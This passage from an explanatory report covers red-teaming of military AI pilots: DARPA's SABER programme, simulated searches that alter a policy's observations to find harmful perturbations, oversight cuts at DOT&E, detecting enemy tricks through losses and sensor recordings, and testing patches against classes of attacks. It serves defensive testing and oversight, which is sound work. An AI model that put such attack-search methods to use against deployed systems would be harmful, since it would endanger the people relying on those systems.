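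SABER also leaves out much of what a fighter would face. Its drone hovers and manoeuvres slowly compared with a jet, and probably carries no radar. The programme covers "discriminative" models, which interpret data, so the attacks concentrate on perception and largely leave out an enemy pilot who looks for manoeuvres that beat the policy. DARPA told bidders to assume that the systems would operate independently, not in swarms, and with a human on the loop, supervision that a solo AI pilot would lack. The programme does not develop defences either, though the red team will tell the systems' developers what it finds.

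### Awards and results so far

The three public awards total about $12.6 million. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists a contract of up to $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin, running from February 2026 to January 2028. It also lists 51 bids for the work. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports $3.9 million for BAE Systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Lockheed Martin also makes AI pilots, including the one that flew the X-62A's infrared intercepts. That experience should help it find weaknesses, but an air force would want someone else to attack Lockheed Martin's own products.

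With a February 2026 start, the planned schedule puts the ground exercise between June 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise between March and November 2027. Up to three ground experiments could therefore have taken place by December 2026. DARPA does not appear to have published results from any of them. The public may see little even after the programme ends, because participants in the exercises need a secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

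### Searching for attacks in simulation

An air force can look for its AI pilot's weaknesses before a field exercise. It owns the policy, so it can run white-box attacks in a simulator as often as it likes, an advantage that most enemies won't have. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, described one way to do this in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train policies to play a strategy game called CyberStrike. They altered chosen parts of what a policy observed at chosen moments, and ranked the alterations by how much harm they did. They also checked whether the attacks worked on policies with other network designs or training methods.

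Engineers can use the ranking to decide which measurement to protect, and when. If a false distance reading does most of its damage in the last seconds before a shot, the aircraft needs an independent way to measure distance during those seconds. But a strategy game is much simpler than air combat, and engineers would still have to find out which of the harmful alterations a decoy or a transmitter could produce.

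Testing every combination of alterations quickly becomes impractical. If an AI pilot observes 100 numbers and makes 15,000 decisions in a five-minute fight, there are 1.5 million ways to alter one number at one moment. A thousand processors that each replay a fight in one second would test them all in 25 minutes. Testing every pair of alterations would take the same processors about 36 years. Engineers therefore need attack programs that learn to find weaknesses, as the adversarial policies did in Go, but these don't give the assurance that an exhaustive search would.

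If the simulator models a radar as a list of correct positions, no search will find a weakness to false echoes. Flight tests are most useful for finding such omissions. A red team could try the simulator's most harmful attacks on the real aircraft and record where the simulator predicted the wrong outcome.

### Who would do the testing

The National Academies' 2023 study for the US Air Force found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing systems that contain AI, and recommended that it appoint a senior leader to champion such testing. The Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. Three months later, Bastian told SABER's bidders that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines to certify, accredit and employ AI red teams. He also said these teams lacked test grounds where they could combine physical and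 digital attacks. The Pentagon may therefore not have people qualified to carry out demanding tests, even if its manual requires them.

The Pentagon has since cut posts at the office that would judge the results. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work before troops receive them, and DARPA named the office as an intended user of SABER's methods. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The number was back up to 45 by September. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled.

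The cuts affected the skills that counter-AI testing needs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to Military Times, staff pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, and the reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. New units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office, so some relevant capacity has increased. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults but identified no case of this happening.

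Hegseth has defended faster buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A long test programme does leave troops fighting with older weapons while they wait. That trade makes sense for faults that soon show up in use, but it is much worse for a weakness that only an enemy knows about, because the enemy can wait to exploit it until an important battle.

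Meanwhile, the amount of testing work is growing. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that the Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected policy to change more often. Frequent changes to policy and software call for repeated testing. In another review, GAO had recommended that the Pentagon's rules require iterative testing, including with digital models of the weapon. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of that review's 13 recommendations.

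Outsiders will find it harder to check whether any of this is happening. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website in 2026 and two members of Congress demanded an explanation. It is reasonable to keep a particular weakness secret, because publishing it would help an enemy. But a report can state that a red team attacked an aircraft, how much access the team had and whether the aircraft met its requirement, without explaining how any attack worked.

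### Noticing an attack on a solo aircraft

No test can find every weakness, so an air force also depends on repairing those that an enemy finds first. RAND's team allowed days to weeks for developing a countermeasure, and hours more for distributing the software. This work can start only after somebody notices the attack, which is harder with a solo aircraft.

An air force would be slow to detect a new enemy trick from its losses alone. Suppose it flies 20 missions a day and normally loses 8 per cent of the aircraft, or 1.6 a day. An enemy then finds a trick that doubles the losses. Ordinary variation hides the change at first. After about five days, total losses are three standard deviations above normal, and the air force has lost eight more aircraft than usual. If a countermeasure then takes two weeks to develop, it would lose another 22 above the normal rate.

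A weaker trick can do more damage before anyone notices, so the air force can't rely on losses alone to reveal that something is wrong. If the trick raises the loss rate only from 8 to 10 per cent, the losses take about 83 days to stand out to the same degree, and the air force has lost 33 extra aircraft by then.

Recordings of raw sensor data would reveal more. At 10 megabits a second, an hour of data takes up 4.5 gigabytes, which is easy to store on board. Sending it home by radio is much harder and could give away the aircraft's position. An aircraft could instead send a few numbers to a nearby wingman whenever its sensor readings conflicted or its policy made an abrupt change, so that some record would survive a crash. Aircraft that an enemy fools but doesn't destroy are especially valuable because they bring back the full recording.

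Analysts also need independent evidence to compare the recording with. If an AI pilot bombs a decoy, its own data may show a successful attack on a missile launcher, and only a later photograph of the wreckage will show that the target was made of plywood. If it flies past a hidden launcher, its data will show an empty field. An air force could check a random sample of missions, including ones that seemed to go well, against satellite pictures and intercepted communications. It would need to assign people to that work before the war. Programmes don't always seem to do so, given that some officials told GAO they didn't know whether anyone would monitor their AI system in service.

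A suspicious loss has several possible explanations. The enemy may have jammed a sensor, found a flaw in the policy or flown better, or a part may have failed. Engineers can narrow these down by replaying the recorded inputs through the same software. If the software repeats the mistake the aircraft made, they can correct one input at a time to see which one caused it. If it makes sensible decisions in the replay, they should suspect the hardware or a change to the software on the aircraft.

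### Does the patch fix one attack or a class of them?

Engineers can often adapt a model quickly once they know what is wrong. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that software for off-road vehicles in DARPA's RACER programme can adapt to a new environment in roughly a day, whereas earlier vehicles often needed weeks of retraining. That makes the short end of RAND's estimate believable. But adapting to an attack is probably harder, because engineers may have only one damaged recording to work from, while they can collect as many pictures of a desert as they need. The enemy will also try something else once the first trick stops working.

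Beating the recorded attack shows only that a retrained policy can beat that recording. A better test would use attacks that the policy hasn't practised against. Engineers could produce five variations of the enemy's trick, train the policy on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this with a different variation left out each time. If the policy resists every variation left out, it has probably learned something about that class of attack, but if it fails, it has memorised examples. Even a pass covers only the variations that the engineers thought of, so a red team should then look for new attacks on the retrained policy. Versions of KataGo trained to resist ring attacks learned to beat the ones they had practised against but still lost to new ones.

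The patch may also damage something that used to work. The simulated runner that was trained only against a blocker lying on the ground lost the ability to beat a normal one. Engineers have to repeat the old tests as well as run the new ones, and the enemy can keep using the trick until they finish. In the meantime, an air force could send out a temporary restriction within hours, such as a ban on approaching from the angle where the trick works, and replace it with a retrained policy after proper testing. The restriction should expire on a set date because it is predictable, and an enemy may learn to exploit it too.

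Some repairs cover a whole class of attacks because they don't depend on retraining. A hand-written rule about passing eliminated KataGo's first weakness. A radar that measures distance directly would defeat any printed pattern that works by making a target look farther away, including patterns that nobody has designed yet. Such a repair can still fail if the enemy finds a way to deceive the radar too. Adding a sensor to an aircraft also takes far longer than the days or weeks that RAND estimated for software, so an air force has to decide before a war which independent measurements its AI pilot will need.
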